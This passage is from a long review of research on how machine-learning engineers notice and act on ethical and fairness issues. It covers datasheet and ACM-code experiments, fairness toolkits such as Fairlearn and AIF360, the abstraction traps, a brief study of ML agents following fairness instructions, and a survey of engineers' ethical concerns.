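Seven of 11 is a much higher proportion than four of 12, but the groups were very small. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.22, meaning that if the datasheet made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 22% of the time. Boyd published the experiment in 2021 as *Datasheets for datasets help ML engineers notice and understand ethical issues in training data*, a stronger claim than these counts justify. A study would need roughly 40 people in each group to detect a difference of this size reliably.

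Screen recordings show that four of the seven raised their first issue while reading the datasheet, and the other three while looking at the project description or the photographs. Leaving out those four gives three out of 11, which is close to the rate in the group without a datasheet. The datasheet could therefore account for the whole difference, although some of those four might have noticed a problem later anyway.

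One participant read the whole datasheet in order and at first jokingly dismissed much of it ("do I care?"). The participant then reached a question about whether anyone had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs. Nobody had, and the participant said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". Others reacted to purely technical passages. One began to think about racist software while reading about how the images were sampled.

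### Why a missing cue fits better than a missing concept

The answers to the questions Boyd asked afterwards are more informative than the comparison between the groups. Of the 23 participants, 22 named an issue, whereas engineers who lacked any relevant concept would have had nothing to say when asked about ethics. The exception had a datasheet but did not read it. Four people first raised an issue in answer to questions that did not mention ethics. Most participants evidently had a suitable concept but needed a prompt to apply it, which is the narrower version of Gogoll's claim.

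This may be true only of well-known issues. Researchers had already shown that face recognition made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women, and the experiment took place during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. Within 90 seconds, one participant mentioned a project about bias in face recognition. People might not think of problems such as using cost as a proxy for illness, even when asked. By Boyd's count, 15 participants pointed out that the photographs were unrepresentative, but very few objected to predicting crimes. Some of the rest may have considered it acceptable.

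The datasheet gave people facts as well as a cue. Anyone could see that most of the photographs showed white men, but only people with the datasheet knew where the photographs came from. Some of the others may have said nothing about consent because they lacked information, which Gogoll treats as a separate problem. Boyd suggests that people without a datasheet may instead have noticed issues but not thought them relevant to the task. Their silence would then look more like technical/social dualism than a failure to notice.

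Boyd had planned to ask participants what made them notice each issue, but they struggled to answer and instead talked about what they already knew about the subject. Their difficulty is another reason for caution about recollections like Gioia's.

Participants who noticed the same issue often disagreed about it. One thought a false match could put a shopper's life at risk and asked whether saving a $500 ring was worth that risk. Another preferred false alarms to missed thieves. They also disagreed about the photographs. Some wanted the mix of faces to match the shops' customers, some wanted equal numbers from each group, and others wanted whatever mix made the software equally accurate for everyone.

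### Reading a code of ethics

Professional bodies publish codes of ethics partly to guide decisions like these. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing professionals, says its code is meant to be "a basis for ethical decision making". In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code changes what developers say they would do.

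They recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version and could open the full text. Everyone then read 11 vignettes, or short descriptions of dilemmas, and for each one chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

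The vignettes came from a developers' forum, an earlier study of business students and the news. In one, a developer could take work home on a personal hard drive or stay late at the office. This resembled a dispute in which the self-driving car company Waymo sued Uber after an engineer took Waymo's code home and then joined Uber. In another, a developer could write software that cheats a test, like the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars that cheated emissions inspections.

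The code made no statistically significant difference to how either students or professionals answered any vignette. The result did not change when the researchers excluded the two students who had neither spent time on the page about the company nor opened the full code.

This is reasonable evidence that showing developers a code just before a decision does not have a large effect, but it does not rule out smaller ones. On a vignette about collecting users' data, for example, 44% of students without the code chose one of the two actions, compared with 28% of those who had it. A sample of 63 is too small to distinguish that gap from chance. Other vignettes left little room for the code to help. In one, about 84% of professionals in each group chose to stay late at the office.

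The control group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested whether the ACM code adds anything to a general reminder. It had no comparison group without a reminder.

Most importantly for an interpretive deficit, participants had little need to notice problems themselves, because each vignette described one in a few sentences and offered two ways to respond. A developer who would never stop to think about the 72-hour cache could still give a sensible answer to a vignette about it. The result therefore concerns judgment, or at least what people say about their judgment, and a code might still help people notice issues in their own work.

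Preliminary interviews suggested that noticing is hard to study. McNamara and colleagues asked software engineering researchers about ethical decisions they had made, and concluded that participants might be unable to recall any or uncomfortable discussing them. Both explanations are plausible, and Barocas and boyd would add that people may remember such decisions as technical ones.

### Students who remembered the Volkswagen scandal

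After reading the vignettes, participants could say whether any resembled a news story. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them had agreed to write the cheating software. Judging from the response counts, 12 of the other 44 students had agreed. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, and 42 of the 105 professionals had agreed.

McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may decide differently if they see the connection between their own work and a notorious case. A vivid precedent could well be a better cue than a general principle, which was of little use to Gioia in the recall office. But the researchers did not randomly assign which students knew about the scandal. Students who follow the news may already be more cautious, and those who had already refused may have been more likely to mention the case. Knowing that Volkswagen had paid about $30 billion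 could also have made students afraid of getting caught, in which case the story worked as an incentive.

### Biased data, a reminder and technical advice

What engineers say about bias may have little to do with the software they produce. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) measured the software itself. About 400 people each wrote a program to predict job applicants' scores on a maths test from biographical details like those on an application form. Most participants were students doing this as graded homework for a university machine learning course, and 60 were freelance engineers. The researchers then ran the programs on 20,000 people whose real scores they knew, which produced 8.2 million predictions.

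The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The control group received training data in which certain kinds of people were missing. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) explain in the experiment's public registration, also called *Biased Programmers?*, that the sample mostly contained people who fitted stereotypes about who is good at maths, and so was biased against women. A second group received data without this problem. The other two groups received the biased data and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one of them also received a short, plainly written guide to correcting for an unrepresentative sample.

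Within each group, the researchers also varied the rewards by setting one of two accuracy thresholds for passing and offering one of two amounts of extra credit. They measured accuracy on a representative population, so a student who corrected the bias would get a better grade. Finally, they submitted pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender, to see whether a program treated them differently.

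Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions, and better data reduced it. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working longer and responding more strongly to the rewards, apparently because good data made extra effort seem worthwhile.

The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mostly by reducing variance, not bias. Variance is how widely the predictions scatter. Together with the square of the bias, in its statistical sense, it makes up the average squared error, if one ignores the part that nobody could predict:

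average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a group of women would score 270 on average, and four engineers' programs predict 230, 240, 260 and 270. The average prediction is 250, which is 20 points too low. The average squared error is 650, of which 400 comes from bias and 250 from variance. Suppose a reminder then makes the engineers more careful, and their programs predict 245, 250, 250 and 255. The average squared error falls to 412.5, but 400 of that is still bias. The programs have become more accurate and more consistent, but they still underestimate the women's scores by 20 points on average.

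Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most of those given it did not follow it, and the group's programs were worse overall than those of engineers who had only the reminder. When Cowgill and Dell'Acqua registered the experiment, they warned that programmers might misunderstand the advice, ignore it or apply it incorrectly.

Cowgill and colleagues also found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people who scored low on a psychological test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. However, engineers of the same gender, especially men, tended to make similar errors, so averaging the predictions of a man and a woman cancelled out more of the errors than averaging those of two men. A mixed team may do better even if none of its members is better at recognising bias.

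### Noticing, judging and building

The three experiments measured different steps, so their results need not conflict, although the datasheet seemed to help while the code and the reminder did little for ethics or bias. Boyd measured noticing, and came closest of the three to measuring it without a prompt. McNamara and colleagues measured judgment about issues that others had already identified. Cowgill and colleagues measured only the finished programs, so an engineer who never thought about bias could look the same as one who worried about it and failed to correct it.

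The reminder in the field experiment is the closest equivalent to Boyd's datasheet, because both drew attention to possible bias in the data. If a missing cue had been the only obstacle, the reminder should have made the programs much less biased. Boyd's transcripts suggest why a reminder might not be enough, since engineers can notice a problem and still plan a poor fix. Two participants noticed the lack of dark-skinned faces. One planned to darken photographs of light-skinned people automatically, but the other rejected that idea because facial features differ too.

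Lack of skill is a separate obstacle from the six explanations for an engineer's silence, because it affects people who have already noticed a problem and want to act. It also fits the field experiment better than indifference does, since correcting the data would have improved the participants' grades or bonuses. Because of that incentive, participants who did correct the data may not have seen the problem as an ethical one.

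A better experiment would follow the same engineers through all three steps. Researchers would record what the engineers noticed unprompted, ask later what they thought should happen, and test the finished software. The experiment would also use an issue that is not already well known.

### Newer experiments

More recent studies cover some of this ground, although none of those described here repeats any of the three earlier experiments. Ferman and Finamor (2025) tested part of Weick's idea that people stop to think only when something interrupts them. They gave a coding task to applicants for research jobs at an international economic organisation, and randomly varied whether a simple coding mistake would lead to an expected or an unexpected result. Applicants were almost 20% more likely to detect the mistake when the result was unexpected. The task had nothing to do with ethics, but the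 health-care risk score could have escaped scrutiny in the same way, because its cost predictions looked right.

A tool can also create the interruption. In Harrison, Bryson and colleagues' *JupyterLab in Retrograde* (2024), 51 data scientists built a model to approve or reject loan applications. Some saw automatic notifications throughout the work, some only at the end, and some not at all. The notifications pointed out, for example, that the data included race, that another variable might be a proxy for it, or that the model performed differently for different groups.

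People who saw the notifications throughout were far less likely to use characteristics such as race to make predictions, and their models performed more evenly across racial groups. They were also less likely to discard every record with a missing value, which can remove more people from one group than from another without anyone noticing. Some said the notifications were the reason. Participants without the tool had the data to calculate the same information but did not do so, which again suggests a missing cue. A notification about proxies is also what the data engineer in Gogoll's insurance company would have needed when adding the census data.

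*Eliciting fairness via micro-ethics embedded interfaces for machine learning workflows* reports a similar effect in a ten-minute task with 34 participants and mortgage data. Some saw a notice whenever they selected an attribute such as race or gender, and a visual explanation of the model after training it. They used fewer of these attributes, and their models came closer to treating qualified applicants from different groups equally. But their ratings of moral acceptability did not differ significantly from those of participants who saw only performance figures. They may have followed the notice as they would any other software warning, without seeing the choice as an ethical one.

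A short text can apparently also change how data scientists work. In *Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 data scientists two modelling tasks, one on bank loans and one on housing benefits. Some received a short story about unfairness at the top of the task. The loan story described the history of discrimination in lending and mentioned research on unfair offers to women. Others received a toolkit for measuring bias, and a control group received neither. Both the story and the toolkit led to more responsible practices and fairer models, with no loss of accuracy. The toolkit improved fairness more but took more mental effort, while the story increased motivation more, particularly among people who could identify with the disadvantaged group.

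This seems to conflict with the field experiment, in which a reminder did little to reduce bias. The story may have worked better because it named a particular harm to particular people in the same line of business. The tasks also differed, since an engineer can stop using gender as an input in seconds, but correcting for people missing from the data requires a technique many engineers do not know. There were also only 12 participants. Anyone who reads a story about discrimination before building a model can guess what the researchers hope to see, so the effect might be weaker in an ordinary week at work.

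AI agents can now build software, so researchers have given them similar prompts. Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026), in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, had two agents build software to recognise skin cancer in photographs. The instructions, written as if by a dermatologist, came in four versions. The simplest did not mention fairness, and the next added "Be fair towards skin tone". The third asked for a minimal gap in performance between light and dark skin, and the most detailed also suggested methods for achieving this. The researchers ran each agent seven times with each version.

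With the first two versions, one of the agents, AIDE, wrote programs that did not read the column recording skin tone. When asked for a minimal gap, it checked fairness correctly and tried to improve it in three of seven programs. When methods were suggested, it did both in all seven. Unlike most of the engineers in the field experiment, AIDE followed the technical advice every time, but the programs were no fairer. Many gave more weight to the less common skin tones during training, yet their accuracy in telling malignant from benign growths on the darkest skin was often close to chance. Software written by human experts was more accurate and fairer.

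The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1, which is far behind the best models of late 2026, and newer ones may well do better. But Richter and colleagues point out that companies advertise these agents to people with little technical knowledge, such as doctors, who may not know to ask about skin tone or how to check the answer. Better models might not solve this problem.

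## Fairness toolkits: what they bring into view and what they leave out

In Harrison and colleagues' experiment, data scientists built fairer models when software notified them about race and its possible proxies. Engineers can find similar support in fairness toolkits, which are software or written guides meant to help developers measure, discuss or reduce unfair differences in how a system treats groups. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) describes two of the best-known free software packages, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 (AIF360). Microsoft Research started Fairlearn, which an open community of developers now maintains. IBM's AIF360 offers more than 70 ways of measuring bias and nine algorithms for reducing it.

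A toolkit could reduce an interpretive deficit by making fairness one of an engineer's ordinary working categories. An engineer who can calculate fairness with a few lines of code can test for it routinely, just as they test for speed or accuracy. But they may come to think that fairness is whatever the software calculates, and overlook problems it doesn't measure.

### Groups, metrics and mitigation

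An engineer using a software toolkit chooses which groups to compare, usually by selecting a column of the data such as sex or age. The software then calculates a fairness metric, a number that measures how differently the model treats those groups. If the difference seems too large, the engineer can apply a mitigation algorithm designed to reduce it, then calculate the metric again.

Even choosing the groups takes knowledge that an engineer may not have. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten major companies and surveyed another 267 practitioners. One technical director told them that people usually start with ethnicity and gender, but that the right groups depend on the product. For software that marks essays, whether the writer is a native speaker may matter more. Another team's customers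 complained that its image software kept misidentifying celebrities from certain countries. The developers struggled to add better photographs because nobody on the team knew what those celebrities looked like.

Groups also overlap, and *AI Fairness Checklist*, by Madaio, Stark and colleagues, warns that comparing them one characteristic at a time can hide unfair treatment. Suppose a company receives equal numbers of applications from white men, white women, Black men and Black women. It selects 20% of the white men, 20% of the Black women, 80% of the white women and 80% of the Black men. An engineer who checked sex and race separately would find no difference, because the company selected half of the men, half of the women, half of the white applicants and half of the Black applicants.

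The data often lacks the column that a toolkit needs to compare groups. Many of the teams that Holstein and colleagues interviewed could not get individual users' race or gender, sometimes because of privacy rules for schoolchildren's data. One team that worked on hiring software built a program to guess applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but decided it was too unreliable to use. The data engineer in Gogoll's insurance company would face the same obstacle because the pricing system does not record customers' race. The engineer could install Fairlearn and still have no racial groups to compare.

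Mitigation algorithms can act before, during or after training, and *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) gives an example of each. Disparate impact removal changes the data before training to make the groups' figures more alike, while keeping each person's rank within their own group. A prejudice remover adds a term to the objective that the model is trained to optimise. Reject option classification changes some of the trained model's decisions without changing the model itself.

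### Two definitions of a fair selection

Whether a model looks fair can depend on the metric. Demographic parity requires a model to select the same proportion of applicants from each group. Equalised odds requires this separately for qualified and unqualified applicants. To calculate equalised odds, the software needs a label recording whether each applicant is qualified.

Let S = 1 mean that the model selects an applicant, and let Y be the label, with Y = 1 for qualified and Y = 0 for unqualified. For two groups, A and B:

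Demographic parity: P(S = 1 | A) = P(S = 1 | B)

Equalised odds: P(S = 1 | Y, A) = P(S = 1 | Y, B), for both Y = 1 and Y = 0

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job. The employer's records label 50 people in group A and 20 in group B as qualified. In both groups, the model selects 90% of the applicants labelled qualified and 30% of the others.

| | Group A | Group B |
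|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Labelled qualified | 50 | 20 |
| Selected from those labelled qualified | 45 | 18 |
| Selected from the others | 15 | 24 |
| Total selected | 60 | 42 |

The model meets equalised odds exactly, yet it selects 60 people from group A and only 42 from group B, a ratio of 0.70. Under US hiring guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is generally a sign of possible discrimination. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2022) reports that one toolkit, Audit-AI, takes its standard of fairness from those guidelines. An engineer could therefore find that the same model passes one respectable test and fails another.

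The disagreement does not come from a mistake in the model. If q is the proportion of a group labelled qualified, the proportion selected is:

0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.6q

A model will select fewer people from a group with a lower q. It can meet both definitions only if q is the same in both groups, or if it selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which makes it useless for finding qualified people.

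Mitigation cannot remove this conflict. To reach demographic parity without rejecting anyone already selected from group A, the employer would have to select 18 more people from group B. If all 18 came from the 80 not labelled qualified, it would select 42 of those 80, or 52.5%, compared with 30% of the corresponding people in group A, so the model would no longer meet equalised odds.

### Whether to trust the label

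Which result matters depends largely on whether the label is accurate. Suppose the job is driving a lorry and the label records who holds a licence. The 18 extra people from group B could not legally do the job, and the gap between 60 and 42 reflects a real difference in who can. The employer might still want to close the gap, for example by paying for driving lessons, but the model's selections would not have caused it.

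Now suppose the label comes from past managers who underrated people from group B, and that 50 people in each group are actually qualified. The managers recognised only 20 of the 50 in group B. The model selects 18 of those 20. If it selects the other 30 at the same rate as everyone else without the label, it picks nine of them. That makes 27 of the 50 qualified people in group B, or 54%, compared with 90% in group A. The toolkit would still calculate 90% for both groups, because its only data on who is qualified are the managers' judgments.

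Demographic parity does not use the label, so in this case it would have drawn attention to the problem. But the data are the same whether the managers' labels were accurate or prejudiced, so no calculation on them can show which is true. Someone has to know how the managers made their judgments. The health-care risk score, whose developers used cost as the label, would also have passed many tests, because those tests assume the label is accurate.

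### Changing the problem to fit the software

Deng and colleagues watched people use toolkits for the first time. They recruited practitioners who had already come across fairness problems at work, and 11 completed the study. Participants received data on about 650 students at Portuguese secondary schools and built a model to help teachers decide who needed extra tutoring. In an hour-long online session, they then explored Fairlearn and AIF360 for about half an hour, chose one and tried to apply it to their model, thinking aloud.

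Seven participants tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive columns such as sex. None considered whether other columns might act as proxies. They evidently knew that a model could treat girls and boys unfairly, but they knew little about how to prevent it. A toolkit might help here, because an engineer has to keep the sensitive column to compare the groups, even if the model does not use it.

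The toolkits also led some participants to change what their models predicted. Seven had started with regression, which predicts a quantity such as a student's grade. Five of them switched to classification, which sorts people into categories, after seeing that both toolkits gave it more support. A predicted grade shows roughly how far behind each student is, so a school could give the most help to those furthest behind. A yes-or-no prediction of whether a student needs tutoring doesn't show this. Only two participants objected to letting the software's features determine the type of model.

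Most participants then copied code from the toolkits' examples, and only one thought through what a particular metric or choice of sensitive column would imply. Programmers often copy examples when they learn a new package, and these participants had little time. But several said they would do the same at work, and in a separate survey, 14 of the 24 people who answered a question about this said they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem. Whoever wrote the example also chose its metric, so an engineer who copied a test for equalised odds into the hiring model would not find out about the 60 and the 42.

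The participants were not especially confident in their own judgment. Four wanted to show their analysis to experts in the field, and one said they would talk to education and legal experts before building any model. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) later found that some practitioners go beyond their official jobs to explain fairness concepts to colleagues in other roles and agree with them on what to expect from an evaluation. This work resembles the translation layer that Gogoll recommends, but it depends on individuals volunteering to do it.

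Some fairness problems do not suit these metrics. Holstein and colleagues distinguish between harms from unfairly sharing out something limited, such as jobs or loans, and harms from how a system represents people. In an example of the second kind, one team's software often described female doctors in photographs as nurses. The team noticed this because it had carefully designed a set of test images, and it solved the problem by replacing both "doctor" and "nurse" with "healthcare professional". This was a sensible product decision that no mitigation algorithm would have produced.

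### Numbers without judgment

In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 practitioners to find out whether toolkits change what engineers think about. Twenty had used Fairlearn or AIF360, and ten had no practical experience with fairness. The ten newcomers first worked on a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. After a tutorial on one of the toolkits, they worked on a second model to predict how much medical care people would use.

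During the hospital task, the newcomers did not think about fairness without prompting. After the tutorial, they discussed how their model's predictions might be unfair, compared metrics and considered ways to reduce the differences. One said that the toolkit "made me realize that it's not only about the dataset". The researchers saw no change in how participants thought about wider harms, such as whether anyone should use a model for this purpose or whether collecting the data invaded people's privacy.

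The second task also had a similar problem to the health-care score, because how much care people use is a poor guide to how ill they are. A model could do well on a fairness metric without anyone noticing this problem.

The before-and-after comparison had no control group of newcomers who did both tasks without a tutorial in between, so the newcomers may have improved through practice or because an interviewer kept asking about their choices. One participant, asked whether the toolkit had changed their view of harms, gave more credit to the discussion as a whole. This supports the idea that the newcomers had lacked a cue, but the interviewer may have provided it as much as the software did.

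Twelve of the 30 used the toolkits uncritically. They either calculated every available metric without considering what it meant, or accepted a model once a few metrics, often chosen arbitrarily, reached certain values. Six of the ten newcomers did this, compared with four of the nine people with some experience of fairness and two of the 11 with the most. Experience may have made people more careful, or careful people may have been more likely to stay in the field.

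How participants had learned about fairness also seemed to matter. All ten who had discussed it with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines chose metrics to suit the case. Half of those who had learned about metrics mainly from code looked at every metric without thinking about what each one meant. The groups were small, and people who seek out such discussions may already be more thoughtful about fairness.

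Three participants who knew a lot about machine learning but had no training in fairness compared the model's performance across groups, without knowing the term "equalised odds". Some people with less technical experience had received training in fairness but did not make this comparison. An engineer therefore does not need the vocabulary of fairness to think of the comparison, and may not think of it even after learning the vocabulary.

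Mitigation requires judgment as well. If an employer uses a lower cut-off score for group B, two applicants with the same score may get different results because of their group. Balayn and colleagues note that this can itself count as direct discrimination. One participant thought a company would find it hard to admit publicly that it changed its model's decisions in this way. An engineer who declines to use such a method may have considered fairness carefully and disagreed with the toolkit's version of it.

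### Checklists that prompt a discussion

Some toolkits consist of questions. A program called Deon, for example, adds an ethics checklist to a data science project. Questions can help people recognise fairness problems they have overlooked. Holstein and colleagues began by asking six product managers whether they had ever encountered fairness problems. Some did not realise that they had until the interviewer asked whether such problems might have gone undetected, or whether anything else surprising had happened.

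Checklists can also fail badly. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes how airline pilots missed important actions because they skipped items that seemed redundant or combined several into one. Surgeons at first refused to use checklists. Most existing AI checklists consisted of yes-or-no questions, which make a difficult decision look like a matter of compliance. Madaio and colleagues preferred the approach in structural engineering, where checklists are used to make sure that the right people have met and discussed the risks.

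One group of researchers developed their own fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They interviewed 14 people about what they wanted, drafted a list, then revised it over two rounds of workshops with 38 participants. The list covers six stages of a project, from the first idea to changes after release. It includes instructions to "scrutinize" a system's purpose and data for possible harms to different groups and to define the team's own criteria for fairness, but it sets no score to reach.

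Participants mostly liked the idea. One said that people want to do the right thing but "don't know what to ask", which comes close to describing a missing cue. Others worried that teams would complete the items superficially. A data scientist or researcher with a strict procedure might end up with what one participant called "really procedural understandings of fairness". Another remembered colleagues who had completed a security checklist and wrongly assumed that their software was secure.

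Unlike Fairlearn's metrics, this checklist would give a team that followed it a reason to ask where the labels in the hiring data came from. It is less certain that the team would ask. The workshops collected opinions about a draft and did not test whether teams that used it built fairer products. Participants also expected some items to be difficult, especially consulting the people a system might affect. Madaio, Chen and colleagues add in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* that a checklist written for every kind of product may be too general to use until a team has adapted it. Gioia made much the same complaint about codes of ethics.

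### The abstraction traps

Programmers make large problems manageable through abstraction, leaving out details that do not matter for the task. In 2019, Andrew Selbst and colleagues argued that people who try to make software fair often leave out details that do matter. They described five such mistakes, which they called abstraction traps. The tutoring model can illustrate all five.

| Trap | The mistake | Example |
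|---|---|---|
| Framing | Considering too small a part of the situation | Checking the model's recommendations but not which students the teachers then choose |
| Portability | Reusing a method in a setting it does not suit | Copying a metric from an example about bank loans |
| Formalism | Treating a mathematical definition as the whole meaning of fairness | Meeting equalised odds but giving students no way to question a decision |
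| Ripple effect | Ignoring how people change their behaviour once the system is in use | Teachers stop looking out for struggling students because they rely on the model |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the best solution is a technical one | Improving the model when the school could hire another tutor |

The participants who copied code without thinking about the metric clearly risked falling into the portability and formalism traps. The study cannot show whether they would have avoided solutionism, because the researchers had asked them to build a model. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this left participants little room to question whether the school needed one.

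These abstraction traps resemble technical/social dualism, but an engineer who falls into one is already trying to deal with a social problem and leaves out part of it to make the rest calculable. Many of Faulkner's engineers, by contrast, did not count social matters as real engineering.

Wong and colleagues found similar omissions in toolkits themselves. In 2021 they searched for toolkits as a practitioner might, found 57 candidates and analysed 27 in detail, 16 of them from technology companies. Several described fairness as both a social and a technical problem, but most of the practical help was for individual developers and data scientists working on a model. Many toolkits recommended talking to people the system might affect, but gave little advice on how to find those people or what to do if they objected.

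They suggest this could influence what engineers notice, and borrow the anthropologist Charles Goodwin's term "professional vision" for an occupation's shared ways of seeing. If engineers learn about ethics from toolkits, they may not regard anything outside the toolkits as a legitimate ethical issue. This is very close to Gogoll's interpretive deficit, except that the narrow categories come from a tool intended to widen them.

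It is also a prediction, because Wong and colleagues studied toolkit documents and did not watch anyone use the toolkits. Some of those documents contain clear warnings. According to AIF360's documentation, its metrics do not capture the full scope of fairness in every situation, and the makers of another tool say that people must decide which definition of fairness to use. But warnings may have little effect. Balayn and colleagues doubt that practitioners always take notice of the ones in Fairlearn.

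People who develop fairness methods may care about more than the technical part. Fahimi, Russo and colleagues (2024), in *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning*, interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe who researched fair AI. The interviewees were interested in social questions to some extent, but they also had to win funding, hire staff, obtain data and publish papers that other computer scientists would value, which made it hard to fit in work with sociologists or affected communities. A toolkit may therefore contain mostly metrics partly because its developers lacked the time and money to produce much else.

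### Chatbots and other systems without a simple decision

Fairness is unusually easy to measure in the hiring example, because the model makes one decision about each person and there is a record of who was qualified. IBM recommends AIF360 only for similar problems, where a system allocates something or assesses a risk and it is clear which groups to protect. A chatbot doesn't make a single, countable decision about each person. Someone may ask it for medical advice, a joke or a job reference, and whether an answer is unfair may depend on everything they said before.

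In 2018, practitioners who worked on chatbots, web search and tutoring software told Holstein and colleagues that metrics for a single model were not enough and that they needed to test whole systems. One wanted to simulate conversations to find the risky ones. A manager of educational software compared the task to a drug trial, in which researchers measure how a treatment affects different groups of patients. Another team found that an image search for "CEO" returned mostly white men and tried to show a wider range of people, but many users disliked the change because they thought the company was manipulating the results. Calculating the proportion of women in the results would not have resolved this disagreement about fairness.

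Newer tools cover some of these systems. Mim examined 62 public collections of fairness software and found tools for large language models as well as for older kinds of model. Only 20 of the 62 were still actively maintained. An engineer who picks one of the other 42 may find that it does not work with current models or software, although a finished program can remain useful without updates.

AI agents can also take over much of the programming. A better agent than the ones Richter and colleagues tested might do the technical work well and warn that a label looks doubtful. But someone would still have to find out how past managers had judged the applicants, and that information may not be in any file the agent can read.

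### A vocabulary for fairness or a substitute for it

There is reasonable evidence that toolkits give engineers a vocabulary they can use. The ten newcomers in Balayn and colleagues' study started to discuss unfair predictions after a short tutorial. In Deng and colleagues' survey, 32 of 39 respondents said they would explore a toolkit to learn fairness concepts and terms. Dong and colleagues' toolkit experiment was very small, but it is stronger evidence because it had a control group.

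The vocabulary can also help with persuasion. One experienced participant used toolkits to explain fairness to business colleagues who could not write code. Practitioners told Holstein and colleagues that numbers would help them convince their teams that a problem was real and worth solving. In Gogoll's terms, a metric might reduce credibility attenuation as well as the interpretive deficit. For example, a manager may be less likely to dismiss an engineer's unease about the hiring model if the engineer can show a ratio of 0.70.

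Critics of toolkits reply that the vocabulary limits fairness to what it can already express. They can point to the five participants who changed the type of model to suit the software, and to the 12 who accepted metrics at face value. The manager who takes a ratio of 0.70 seriously may also take a perfect score for equalised odds seriously, and end the discussion before anyone has asked about the label.

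Both arguments have some truth in them, but the claim that toolkits narrow engineers' idea of fairness needs evidence that they had a broader idea to begin with. The newcomers apparently did not, since they had hardly considered fairness before the tutorial. Afterwards they had a narrow concept of it, which is an improvement, and the researchers did not find that they thought less about wider harms. The criticism is more plausible for a company where people already discuss fairness in broader terms and a set of passing scores might replace that discussion. These studies could not have detected such a change because they mostly observed individuals on short tasks.

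A toolkit seems most useful for differences already in the data, such as a model's higher error rate for one group. It is much less useful for errors in the data's categories, including bad labels. An engineer who has learned only the metrics may notice the gap between 60 and 42 but not think to ask who decided that only 20 people in group B were qualified.

Engineers also need time to ask about fairness. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021) points out that tools may go unused if they do not fit a team's routines and incentives. In the survey by Holstein and colleagues, only 21% of respondents said that their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, and 36% said that it gave fairness none. The people interviewed were probably more committed to fairness than most, because the researchers had sought out teams whose products had appeared in news stories about bias. Even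 so, many of them worked on fairness in their own time and said that their companies did not generally reward them for it.

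## Engineers who see a problem and cannot act on it

*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) studied the whole range of ethical concerns that engineers have about their work, including fairness. Between May and August 2022, 115 people answered its online survey, and 21 of them also gave an interview. Respondents had been coding for 17 years on average, and only one interviewee worked for one of the biggest technology companies at the time.

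The survey asked whether people had ever had ethical concerns about software they were asked to work on, what they did about them and what came of it. It did not define ethics or list any issues. Military uses came up most often, in 17 answers, followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). One person had worked on navigation software for drones. Another described a sign-up form that sent everything people typed to a marketing platform before they submitted the form. Four people mentioned the environment, three mentioned job losses and three mentioned inequality.

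### From a bug to a whole industry

Some engineers objected to a single mistake and others to their employer's entire business. The more of the business an engineer objected to, the harder the concern was to resolve.

| What the concern was about | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | Wrong results in a simulation of construction cranes | The company investigated and found a data entry error |
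| A feature | Rounding the coordinates of houses in software that decided who could get flood insurance | The client refused to change it and the engineer resigned |
| A product | A job-matching app whose makers had not vetted employers properly | A director told the engineer that their career in the aid sector was more or less over |
| A whole business | Payday lending | The engineer saw no point in raising it |

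The insurance case resembles the problems that Gogoll thinks engineers miss. Rounding a coordinate can put a house on the wrong side of a boundary and leave its owner unable to insure it, yet it looks like a trivial technical choice. The engineer, who had once lost belongings in a flood, noticed the problem and suggested that the software answer "maybe" for houses near a boundary, so that someone could check them. The client said she didn't care, and his manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him. This was more than credibility attenuation, because the client seems to have understood the concern before she rejected it.

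### Workarounds, refusals and resignations

Some engineers proposed technical solutions. One engineer's manager wanted an app to track employees' locations at all times, although most had installed it on their own phones. The engineer suggested switching off the tracking whenever someone left the work site. The manager agreed that the company should not monitor people's comings and goings, but turned down the suggestion because it was too much work.

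Others disguised their ethical reasons. A machine-learning researcher worried that software for identifying faces would help governments watch people. He argued that the team was too small for the project and persuaded his managers to build software that only checks whether two pictures show the same person. An observer would have heard a discussion about staffing. Ethnographers who hear no talk of ethics, as in the rare-bird study, may sometimes be listening to people who have learned not to mention it.

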